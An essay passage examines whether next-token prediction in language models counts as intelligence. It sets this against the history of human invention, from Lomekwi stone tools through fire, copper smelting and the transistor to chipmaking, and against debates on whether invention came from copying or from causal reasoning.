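# Next-token prediction, problem solving and human invention from stone tools to semiconductors

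## What is next-token prediction, and why do some people deny that it is intelligence?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so engineers call the task next-token prediction. Developers first train a model on this task with an enormous body of human writing. Its later abilities, from translating to programming, begin with this training.

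Some critics conclude that a language model can only return likely-sounding words. They contrast this with human history, in which people got from stone tools to semiconductors and, for most of that time, had no text from which to copy the next step. On this view, whatever made that possible is intelligence, and prediction is something else. But "it just predicts the next word" can mean several different things, and not all of them are true of the systems people use in 2026.

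### How a model turns probabilities into text

A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. A common word has its own token, while a rare one such as "knapping" may split into two or three. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms by arithmetic. The output is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026).

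Take the words "She struck the flint with a". The probabilities here are invented, and the last column will matter shortly.

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this token really comes next |
|---|---|---|
| stone | 0.50 | 1.0 bit |
| hammer | 0.25 | 2.0 bits |
| rock | 0.12 | 3.1 bits |
| bone | 0.04 | 4.6 bits |
| spoon | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| all other tokens together | 0.08 | depends on the token |

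To write, the computer samples, which means it draws one token at random in proportion to these numbers. It draws "stone" half the time. If it does, it adds "stone" to the text and runs the network again on "She struck the flint with a stone". This gives a new set of probabilities, perhaps with "until" and a full stop near the top. Drawing "hammer" would have led to a different set. The computer repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end. It never changes an earlier token, though a model can write that its last sentence was wrong and continue from there.

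Most systems also have a setting, called the temperature, that widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities before the draw. In the table, "stone" is twice as likely as "hammer". At a temperature of 0.5 it becomes four times as likely, because the computer squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. At other settings it often picks a different one, and even if it always picked the most probable token, the resulting sentence might not be the most probable sentence.

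### What the training measures

During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the document itself supplies the right answer: it is whatever token the writer put next. The loss is the price the model pays for having given that token too little probability. In bits, it is

loss = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 6.6. An algorithm, backpropagation, then works out how each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, contributed to the loss, and a separate program nudges them so that the actual token would have been a little more probable. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

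The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If a model gives three consecutive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the total loss is 1 + 2 + 6.64 = 9.64 bits. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the three probabilities, 0.00125, and −log₂(0.00125) is also 9.64. Lowering the loss therefore means assigning higher probability to entire human documents.

The formula gives overconfident predictions a higher average loss. Suppose "stone" follows in half of all such sentences and one other word follows in the rest. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "stone" 0.99 and the other word 0.01 has almost no loss when it is right and a loss of 6.6 bits when it is wrong, an average of about 3.3. Some loss also remains however good the model is. Even the best predictor has an average loss of 1 bit per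 toss on a page that records tosses of a fair coin, but a good enough predictor could be nearly certain of the next digit in a page of worked arithmetic. "Probable" here means probable given everything that came before, so predicting well can be demanding.

### Objective, output and process

"Next-token prediction" can refer to the training objective (the loss just described), the form of the output (one token after another, each drawn from a probability distribution), or the process inside the network that computes those probabilities from the text.

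We can learn little about a system's intelligence from the fact that it produces text one token at a time. Every language model does this, however its developers trained it, and a novelist at a keyboard also produces one character at a time. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what process produces its output because, as *Against LLM reductionism* points out, nobody knows in advance which abilities can arise from training on next-token prediction. That objective also describes only the first stage of building a current system.

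Pretraining produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may list more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions. Post-training makes the model usable by training it on examples of good conversations and then on people's ratings of its answers. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) explains that people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training shifts the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. Post-training does not always add ability. The base version of GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on a microeconomics exam and the version trained with human feedback scored 77 per cent, although the two did about equally well across a broad set of tests.

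Reinforcement learning can also use results instead of opinions. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a program that has to pass certain tests. A verifier, meaning anything that checks an answer independently of how likely it sounds, marks each attempt. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable, which changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, 0.5 for "stone" is an estimate of the chance that a human writer would put "stone" next. After reinforcement learning, it is only the rate at which the model chooses "stone", and the model may do so because that choice has tended to work.

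A language model can use tools when it runs. The software around it treats some of its output as commands, runs a search or a program, and adds the result to the text. If the model's code crashes, the next token depends on an error message that no one had written before.

The New Atlantis judged in 2024 that models were still largely representations of the internet, but that this description would become less and less useful. The two sides disagree about how accurate it still is.

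### Three definitions of intelligence

Even someone who knew every detail of how next-token prediction works would need a definition of intelligence before denying that it qualifies. Three definitions that researchers often use lead to different answers.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as a sum:

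Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. The score doesn't depend on how the agent came by its skill, so a system that succeeded widely by continuing text would score as highly as one that did equally well by other means. The formula is hard to apply because no program can compute K in general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also object that no system with finite resources could do well over such a range.

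In 2019 François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, proposed measuring learning instead. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new task differs from the old ones. If two systems play a game equally well, but one learned it in ten rounds and the other in ten million, Chollet's measure rates the first much higher. Under this definition, the huge body of text used to train a language model counts as experience and lowers the credit for a correct answer. The model would earn credit for learning, from a few examples, a task unlike anything in its training data.

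Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. A toolmaker who wants a sharp edge, and changes the angle of the blow when a flake comes off wrong, is intelligent by this definition. Sutton thinks a base model is not, because nothing that happens in the world counts as success or failure for it. The definition is harder to apply to a model that has learned through reinforcement to write programs that pass their tests.

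### The argument from invention

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the research institute Astera, has made the comparison with human history at length. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he starts from the point that random actions practically never add up to an impressive feat, so something has to explain how a system finds the right ones. In his view, the system either searches for actions that achieve its goal or does what skilled people would do in the same situation. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he put the share at 99 per cent, saying that a model writes what it does because people would write that in similar circumstances.

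People still have the brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa, and since then, Byrnes writes, "there were no angels who dropped training data from the heavens". Yet people invented language, science, industry and the rest of a hundred-trillion-dollar economy. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he treats the human brain as proof that a different and more powerful kind of AI is possible.

Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) argues that models lack the full cycle by which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build further on those. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. When he wrote this, models could already generate ideas and often tell a sensible one from a silly one. But a model's correction lasted only as long as the conversation, whereas a person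 who spots a mistake drops the belief for good, and textbook writers leave it out of the next edition. Byrnes allowed that this might change within a year.

In the discussion under the 2026 essay, he credits models with deep knowledge and understanding at the moment of answering, so he does not consider them parrots. His claim is about what happens over centuries. Other sceptics have broader objections. Mitchell denies that models have humanlike intelligence because people are curious, have bodies, intervene in the world and care about what follows. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2022 with the philosopher Jacob Browning that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Read literally, that applies to a base model, but not necessarily to one that has also learned from test results. Futurism's *Large language models will never be intelligent*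 reports that LeCun's alternative is to train models of the three-dimensional world on physical data.

Put as a chain of premises, the argument from invention looks like this:

1. A language model produces probable continuations of human text.
2. People invented technology that no text described.
3. General problem solving is the ability those inventors used, namely finding what works when nobody has written it down.
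4. Producing probable continuations of human text does not bring that ability with it.
5. So a language model is not a general problem solver.

People who make the argument in conversation tend to skip the fourth line. The argument needs it because one system can have two abilities even if their descriptions differ.

A base model produces probable continuations of human text by construction, but whether a model still does so after further training is an empirical question. Byrnes says that his account of imitation covers only pretraining. He also relies on the claim that post-training contributes little, and cites several 2025 papers that play down reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One reader commented on the essay that developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, and that papers from before that shift may not apply much longer. That seems right,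 because results from one mix of training may not hold for another.

The premise about general problem solving is a definition, and much of the disagreement is about that definition. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it hardly matters whether an ability came from text. Chollet's would rate the early inventors as highly intelligent because they had so little knowledge to build on. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Herbert Roitblat sets a broader requirement than either. He argues that a general intelligence must cover everything people do with a problem, including noticing it and finding a useful way to frame it. He lists seventeen things that people supply to a language model, from the training data to the prompt, and only one that the machine does itself, which is adjusting its weights. The list shows that people built the learner, but it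 is weaker evidence about what the finished model can do with a new problem. Humans also owe many of their abilities to genes and teachers.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, object to the definition for a different reason. They hold that people are not general problem solvers either. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player but still loses to ordinary software, and people cannot do the vast majority of possible tasks. If that is correct, the sceptic should drop the word "general" and claim only that models cannot invent useful things, which is narrower and easier to test.

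Evidence matters most for the claim that prediction does not bring invention with it. Roitblat illustrates this claim with an old puzzle. Cut two opposite corners, both red, off a chequerboard and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one could take a very long time. The insight is that every domino covers one black square and one red, and the board now has 32 black squares and only 30 red, so it cannot be done. Roitblat says a model can give this answer because the web is full of explanations of it, but could not find such an insight for a problem whose answer nobody knows. He wrote that in February 2025, and in mathematics it has already proved wrong. Mitchell, who is not an AI enthusiast, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing open problems among AI's achievements.

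Byrnes's version is harder to refute because it concerns whole new fields. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then giving it the textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not go beyond them. His reasoning is that its weights don't change as it reads, so it must work out the unfamiliar concepts again at every token, with only as many steps of reasoning as the network has layers, and eigenvectors can't be understood without first understanding matrix multiplication. Another participant answered that the model can write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write good ones. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

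The claim that people invented things no text described is empirical, and for most of the record it is obviously true, since stone tools are more than two and a half million years old and writing only about five thousand. It is less simple for recent inventions. The physicists who made the first transistor in 1947 had read a lot of physics, though none of it described the transistor. Even without text, people had things to copy, since a child could watch an adult strike flakes from a core. The comparison also sets a species over thousands of generations beside one program answering one question, when no single person ever got from flint to silicon. Byrnes recognizes this and proposes a fairer comparison, which is to seal millions of models in a box with a virtual world, leave them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and see whether they build a science of their own. He believes that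 today's models could not, because without some check on results their errors would pile up. How people kept their own errors from piling up, over a far longer time and mostly without writing, is a question about the archaeological record.

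## How did people get from stone tools to semiconductors?

The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and the first transistor dates from 1947. For roughly four fifths of the time between them, toolmaking became only slightly more complicated. Early toolmakers had no texts to learn from, but they could see immediately whether a blow had worked, because a bad blow left a shattered stone instead of a sharp edge.

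The table lists the main steps. Most of its stone tool dates come from Key's *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026), a review of the African evidence. These are the dates of the oldest finds, so the techniques are probably older.

| Approximate date | Step | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Flaking at Lomekwi, Kenya | Two stones and a forceful blow |
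| 2.9 million years ago | Oldowan flaking | Hitting a hand-held stone near its edge, at the right angle |
| 1.75 million years ago | Acheulean handaxes | Working both faces of a stone towards an intended shape |
| 800,000 years ago | Controlled fire | Feeding a fire and keeping it in one place |
| 500,000 years ago (disputed) | Hafting | A stone point, a handle and a joint that holds |
| 300,000 years ago | Levallois cores | Many shaping blows to prepare for one planned flake |
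| 7,000 years ago | Copper smelting | Ore, charcoal, great heat and little air |
| 1770s to 1840s | Precision machinery | Rigid machines and ways of checking flatness and size |
| 1800 to 1831 | Battery, electric motor and generator | Metals, wire, magnets and a steady current |
| 1947 | Transistor | Very pure germanium and a theory of electrons in crystals |
| 1958 to 1960 | Integrated circuit | An oxide layer on silicon and photographic patterning |
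| 2019 | Mass production with extreme ultraviolet light | Near-perfect mirrors, a vacuum and exploding droplets of tin |

### Stone, fire and glue

*3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (Harmand, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) describes 149 stone artefacts half a million years older than the earliest known member of our genus, Homo. The makers either held a block of stone, called a core, on a flat rock and pounded it, or struck the core against the rock. Oldowan toolmakers later held the core in one hand and struck it with a hammerstone held in the other.

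They kept to this method for hundreds of thousands of years. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya, the oldest 2.75 million years old and the youngest 2.44 million. The toolmaking hardly changed over those 300,000 years, about as long as our own species has existed, even though the climate became drier and less stable.

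In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gaps between dated African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. That doesn't prove that each generation learned it from the last. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could probably have invented tools this simple for themselves. If so, the skill may have lasted because people kept reinventing it, and little knowledge may have accumulated for more than a million years.

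Making a good handaxe takes more control. The maker first chips or grinds the spot where the hammer will land, so that the edge breaks cleanly. The anthropologist Dietrich Stout, in an account from Emory University (2021), calls this kind of work very different from "just slamming the core hard". *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts four nested levels of action in striking an Oldowan flake and six in striking a late Acheulean one, because the maker has to interrupt the main task to do a smaller one first. Key estimates that this preparation of the edge began about 500,000 years ago, more than a million years after the first handaxes. It also demands more force from the hand than any earlier way of handling a core, and may not have been possible until hominins had hands much like ours. Biological evolution therefore took up some of the three million years,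 so not all of that time was spent inventing.

People learned to use fire long before they learned to make it. Archaeologists found burnt bone and ash about a million years old deep inside Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where wildfires don't reach. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested 32 white and grey bones from a deeper layer, between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old, and two methods each identified all 32 as burnt. Early people probably carried the fire in from outside and kept it going until it died. The oldest evidence that anyone could light a fire comes from Barnham in England, about 415,000 years ago. *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that the site has baked soil, heat-shattered handaxes and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives sparks when struck and is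 rare in the area. This evidence is limited, because there are only two fragments of pyrite and the next oldest evidence of fire-making is some 350,000 years younger.

Hafting means fixing a stone point or blade to a handle. None of the parts is much use alone, as *An Experimental Study of Hafting Adhesives* points out, so the maker has to have the finished tool in mind while working on each piece. The same work calls the evidence for spear tips at Kathu Pan in South Africa, about 500,000 years old, controversial, while *An Experimental Investigation of the Functional Hypothesis and Evolutionary Advantage* accepts it. Some later makers used glue, such as the tar that Neanderthals made from birch bark. *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals* concludes that they made it underground, where nobody could watch the process. Unlike a knapper, who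 can correct the next blow after seeing the last one, a tar maker had to wait until the end to find out whether anything had gone wrong.

### When did knowledge begin to accumulate?

Cumulative culture is the build-up of techniques over generations until they exceed what one person could invent alone. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to date its beginning by counting the kinds of step used to make stone tools. They used published descriptions of tools and the waste left by making them. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023) lists 33 kinds of step, such as turning the core, grinding an edge or heating the stone. Each kind counts once however often the maker repeats it, so the count measures the variety of techniques rather than the amount of labour.

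A 2024 study scored 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert. To estimate what people can manage without inherited knowledge, the study also scored tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people in experiments and by random flaking. These all scored between 1 and 6. The figures below come from ScienceAlert and Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

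| Period | Kinds of step in a tool | Compared with the baseline of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | Inside it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Just above it at most |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Up to three times its maximum |

Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives examples of how many steps it took to make early tools. A sharpened flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three. Neanderthal tools took between nine and 13, and a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, took 19 by the magazine's count. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, conclude that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Their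 abstract lists "lucky errors" as well as deliberate improvements among the things that accumulated.

The increase is large, but its date is less certain. In an earlier analysis of 1,197 tool collections, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) concluded that toolmakers already relied on cumulative culture about two million years ago, but warned that dating errors and the larger number of recent sites made it hard to say when the pace picked up. The published dataset has no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa, and small collections may lack uncommon techniques. Wood, rope and nets rot, so people may have built up knowledge of them much earlier without leaving a trace. It is safer to say that people were accumulating techniques by 600,000 years ago than that they started then.

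### Metal, machines and electricity

People began smelting copper nearly 2,000 years before anyone could write about it. A campfire isn't enough, because the ore, often a green stone, has to be heated in burning charcoal with little air. Carbon monoxide from the charcoal then removes oxygen from the ore, and above 1,085 °C the copper melts and runs together. Potters had probably learned to reach such temperatures first. Chemists did not identify oxygen until the 1770s, so for almost the whole history of smelting no one could have explained why it worked.

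Machine builders had to make parts more accurate than the tools they had. James Watt patented an efficient steam engine in 1769, but steam leaked past the piston because nobody could make a large cylinder round enough. The engine became practical in the mid-1770s, when John Wilkinson built a boring machine that held its cutter on a rigid bar supported at both ends.

Joseph Whitworth explained in 1840 how to make a flat surface with no flat surface to copy. A mechanic takes three metal plates, presses two together with dye between them, scrapes away the high spots that the dye marks, and repeats this with every pairing. Two plates can fit each other perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three can fit each other only if they are all flat. The mechanic can therefore verify the result by checking the plates against each other, without an example of the right answer.

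The study of electric currents began largely by accident. In the 1780s Luigi Galvani noticed that a dead frog's leg twitched when it touched two metals, and concluded that the electricity came from the animal. Alessandro Volta thought it came from the metals, and while trying to prove this he built the first battery in 1800. Its steady current made new experiments possible. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted saw a compass needle move near a live wire, and in 1831 Michael Faraday produced a current by moving a magnet through a coil. Theory got ahead of experiment only later, when James Clerk Maxwell's equations of 1865 predicted radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in the late 1880s.

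### The transistor

In the 1930s telephone companies amplified long-distance calls with vacuum tubes, which ran hot and burned out. Mervin Kelly, the director of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to replace them with something solid, and physicists had recently worked out why a crystal might work.

An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. In a crystal the atoms sit so close together that these energies spread into bands with gaps between them. Electrons in a full band carry no net current, because they have no empty states to move into. Felix Bloch described how electrons travel through a crystal in 1928, and in 1931 Alan Wilson used the bands to explain why some solids conduct and others don't. A metal has a partly empty band, while an insulator has a full one with a wide gap above it. In a semiconductor the gap is narrow enough for heat to lift a few electrons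 across. Each leaves a vacancy, or hole, that moves through the crystal like a positive charge.

This step came from theory, which also explained why experimenters had struggled to get the same result twice. Two samples that looked identical could behave quite differently because of traces of impurities too small for chemists of the time to measure. At room temperature, heat frees about 10¹⁰ electrons in a cubic centimetre of silicon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. One phosphorus atom for every billion silicon atoms adds 5 × 10¹³ more, 5,000 times as many as heat frees. Boron has a similar effect but adds holes. Silicon with extra electrons is called n-type, and silicon with extra holes is called p-type.

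Radar research during the Second World War led to purer semiconductors. Radar receivers needed crystal detectors because ordinary vacuum tubes worked poorly at microwave frequencies, so researchers at DuPont and the University of Pennsylvania learned to purify silicon, and a group at Purdue University did the same for germanium. Earlier, in 1940, Russell Ohl at Bell Labs had discovered the p–n junction by accident when he shone a light on a cracked piece of silicon and measured a surprisingly high voltage. Impurities had separated as the molten silicon cooled, leaving one end p-type and the other n-type. The junction between the two types is the basis of solar cells and of most later transistors.

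In 1945 William Shockley used band theory to design an amplifier. He expected a voltage on a metal plate to draw electrons into a thin film of silicon beside it and make the film conduct better. A weak signal on the plate would then control a stronger current. His calculations predicted a large effect, but when his colleagues built the device, they could not detect any.

John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, proposed in 1946 that the electrons were getting stuck at the surface. Atoms there have no neighbours on one side, which creates surface states that trap electrons. Trapped electrons carry no current, and their charge shields the rest of the film from the plate. Very few traps are enough to do this. A field of 100,000 volts per centimetre attracts about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ electrons to each square centimetre of surface, which has about 7 × 10¹⁴ atoms, so one trap for every 10,000 surface atoms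 could hold them all. Surface states also explained the older puzzle of why silicon detectors behaved much the same whichever metal touched them.

Bardeen's theory explained the failure, but overcoming it took much trial and error and some luck. In November 1947, water kept condensing on a cold silicon sample that Walter Brattain was testing. He put the apparatus in liquid to prevent this, and the effect he was measuring grew. Robert Gibney, a chemist, suggested applying a voltage to the liquid, and its ions gathered at the surface and overcame the shielding. Bardeen and Brattain soon had an amplifier, but it worked only for very slow signals because ions move slowly. They switched from silicon to germanium and tried to replace the liquid with a thin layer of oxide, but Brattain accidentally washed the oxide off. With gold now touching bare germanium, he still found an effect, but at voltages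 of the opposite sign to what they had expected.

The gold was feeding holes into the germanium, and these increased the current at a second contact nearby. For this to work well, the contacts had to be about 50 micrometres apart, roughly the width of a hair. Brattain glued gold foil round the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil with a razor blade and pressed the wedge onto the germanium with a spring. This device, the point-contact transistor, amplified a signal on 16 December 1947, and a week later the group demonstrated it to Bell's managers by amplifying speech. It worked on a different principle from the device Shockley had set out to build.

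Shockley soon worked out the theory of a sturdier version, with p-type and n-type layers inside one crystal, but Bell didn't make a good one until 1951, mostly because the materials weren't good enough. Gordon Teal had to learn to grow large single crystals. William Pfann invented zone refining, in which a heater moves slowly along a bar and melts a short stretch at a time. Most impurities dissolve more readily in the molten part than in the solid, so the melt carries them towards one end. If the solid takes up a tenth of the concentration in the melt, the start of the bar is ten times purer after one pass, and the operator can repeat the process. Pfann's method left fewer than one harmful impurity atom in ten billion.

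### From one transistor to a chip

In 1955 hydrogen caught fire in a furnace at Bell Labs, and the resulting water vapour formed a smooth, glassy layer of oxide on the hot silicon inside. Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick found that this layer kept out many impurities. They could etch windows in it to choose which parts of the silicon to make n-type or p-type.

Jean Hoerni, at the start-up Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that the oxide should then stay in place to protect the junctions beneath it. In his planar process of 1959, workers grow the oxide, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, project a pattern onto the coating, etch matching windows in the oxide and let impurities diffuse through them. They repeat this for each layer. Oxide also neutralized most of the surface states that had made Shockley's field-effect transistor fail. By 1960, 15 years after Shockley's attempt, Mohamed Atalla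 and Dawon Kahng at Bell had a working one, and nearly all transistors are now of this type.

In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments put several components into one piece of germanium, but he had to connect them by hand with fine wires. Robert Noyce at Fairchild realized that metal lines could run on top of Hoerni's oxide, since it doesn't conduct. Factories could then print the wiring the same way they printed the transistors.

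After that, much of the progress came from printing smaller patterns. The narrowest line that a machine can print is roughly

w = k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k at 0.32 and NA at 0.33, w is about 13 nanometres, and raising NA to 0.55 brings it down to about 8. To produce this light, a laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum between mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first images with such light in Japan in the mid-1980s. Chipmakers needed more than 30 years to turn that into mass production.

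### Time, people and experiments

At 25 years to a generation, more than 100,000 generations separate Lomekwi from the rise in complexity 600,000 years ago. About 280 generations separate the first copper smelters from the transistor. The integrated circuit followed the transistor by 11 years. Invention sped up partly because many more people were working, and they had writing and better instruments. A few million people lived on Earth before farming, compared with about 2.5 billion in 1950.

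Even so, the number of specialists has had to keep growing. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, about every two years for most of its history. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

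Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which responds to an earlier estimate of 25 times, objects to the word "harder". Chip density had already doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times denser, so the next doubling adds vastly more than the first did. This is a fair objection to measuring productivity in percentages. But the industry still needs all those people for its next doubling, even though AI now helps design the chips.

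The physical experiments are harder to count, but the transistor helps show why people needed them. Bardeen and Shockley knew the best theory of the day and could predict from it that a crystal could amplify. They couldn't predict that surface traps would ruin the first design, or that holes from a gold contact would make a later one work. They learned about the traps from a device that failed, and about the holes from a sample that Brattain had spoiled. Bardeen could explain both results once he had them, whereas the copper smelters had worked for thousands of years without any such explanation.

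## How much of human invention came from understanding, and how much from copying and trial?

Researchers who study the origins of technology disagree about whether the copper smelters or the inventors of the transistor are more typical. Some think that techniques improved mainly because people copied whatever worked and kept the occasional lucky change, often without knowing why it helped. Others think that nobody could copy a tool properly, let alone improve it, without reasoning about how it works. The argument from invention uses technology as evidence of its makers' problem-solving ability, so it depends on reasoning having been the main source of that technology.

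### Copying what works

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people are not clever enough to work out for themselves how to live in even one difficult place. Their example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. To survive a winter there, a person needs tailored caribou-skin clothes, a snow house, a lamp that burns seal fat and a way of catching seals through holes in the ice. Sir John Franklin's ships got stuck there in 1846 with a large library on board, and all the men eventually died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and hunt, and his crew survived.

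Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test, because it had more than a hundred men to feed and some of them were ill. A case from Greenland is more convincing. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors remembered the tools but couldn't make them, and went without them for about 40 years, although the local streams were full of fish. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

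Copying raises a population's skill only when people can also produce improvements or pick them out. In the evolutionary models that Boyd and colleagues describe, copiers multiply because they avoid the effort of experimenting. Eventually many of them are copying other copiers, and what they learn is often out of date. The population then does no better on average than one in which nobody copies.

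Much of the improvement in a tool can come from small changes. A small random change to a fairly good bow has roughly an even chance of helping, whereas a large one almost always makes the bow worse. Copiers don't need to know which features matter. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours because of the way he plaits the sinew. If you copy the plaiting along with the bow's thickness and taper, you get the benefit without knowing which feature caused it. Someone else may combine your uncle's plaiting with a neighbour's design and end up with the best bow in the area without having invented anything.

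Joseph Henrich's best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. Bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces his account, in which Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots. They boil the liquid into a drink but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would reduce the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a mother who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong. Years later her family could develop goitre or paralysis of the legs, and she would have little reason to blame the manioc. Henrich concludes that people often do better trusting a tradition than their own judgement, because they can't see what each step is for.

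Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, object that the hard work comes in the early steps, which have obvious benefits, while the last step is mostly waiting. They asked Darna Dufour, whose research Henrich had used, whether the wait changed the bread. She replied that people liked the sourdough taste and better texture that fermentation gave it. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it. Their objection weakens the case for blind faith, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the process. Without knowing about the cyanide, cooks could improve the recipe by tasting the bread, and the better-tasting bread happened to be safer.

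Taste seems less likely to explain certain food taboos in Fiji, which discourage pregnant women from eating fish that may contain toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women all follow the same rules but give quite different reasons for them.

### Reasoning about objects

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individuals more credit for invention. He thinks people use mental models of cause and effect to design traps, extract poisons and invent tools suited to where they live, and then adjust them after seeing what happens. Language lets them share the results.

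*The elephant in the room* (Osiurak and Reynaud, 2020) argues that technology accumulates because people have technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can see that a saw might cut a plank. Most of this reasoning happens without words, so people who cut things every day may struggle to explain how cutting works.

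Patients with damage to an area on the left side of the brain have trouble using familiar tools and working out how to use new ones. The same area becomes active when healthy people watch someone else use a tool, which suggests that they reason about tools even while learning from others. In other experiments, chains of ten people built paper aeroplanes or wire towers, each learning from people earlier in the chain. The learners' technical-reasoning scores best predicted how much the designs improved, whether people learned by watching or by talking. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a basket-making experiment and also stresses causal reasoning, but warns that working out how someone made an object becomes less plausible as the method becomes harder to see.

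Osiurak and Reynaud agree that nobody could acquire all the knowledge needed to survive in the Arctic, but they argue that anyone could acquire any single piece of it, and that without this ability there would be nothing to accumulate.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, published an experiment that tried to separate improvement from understanding. They asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements.

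The wheel's speed depends partly on its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning:

I = Σ m·r²

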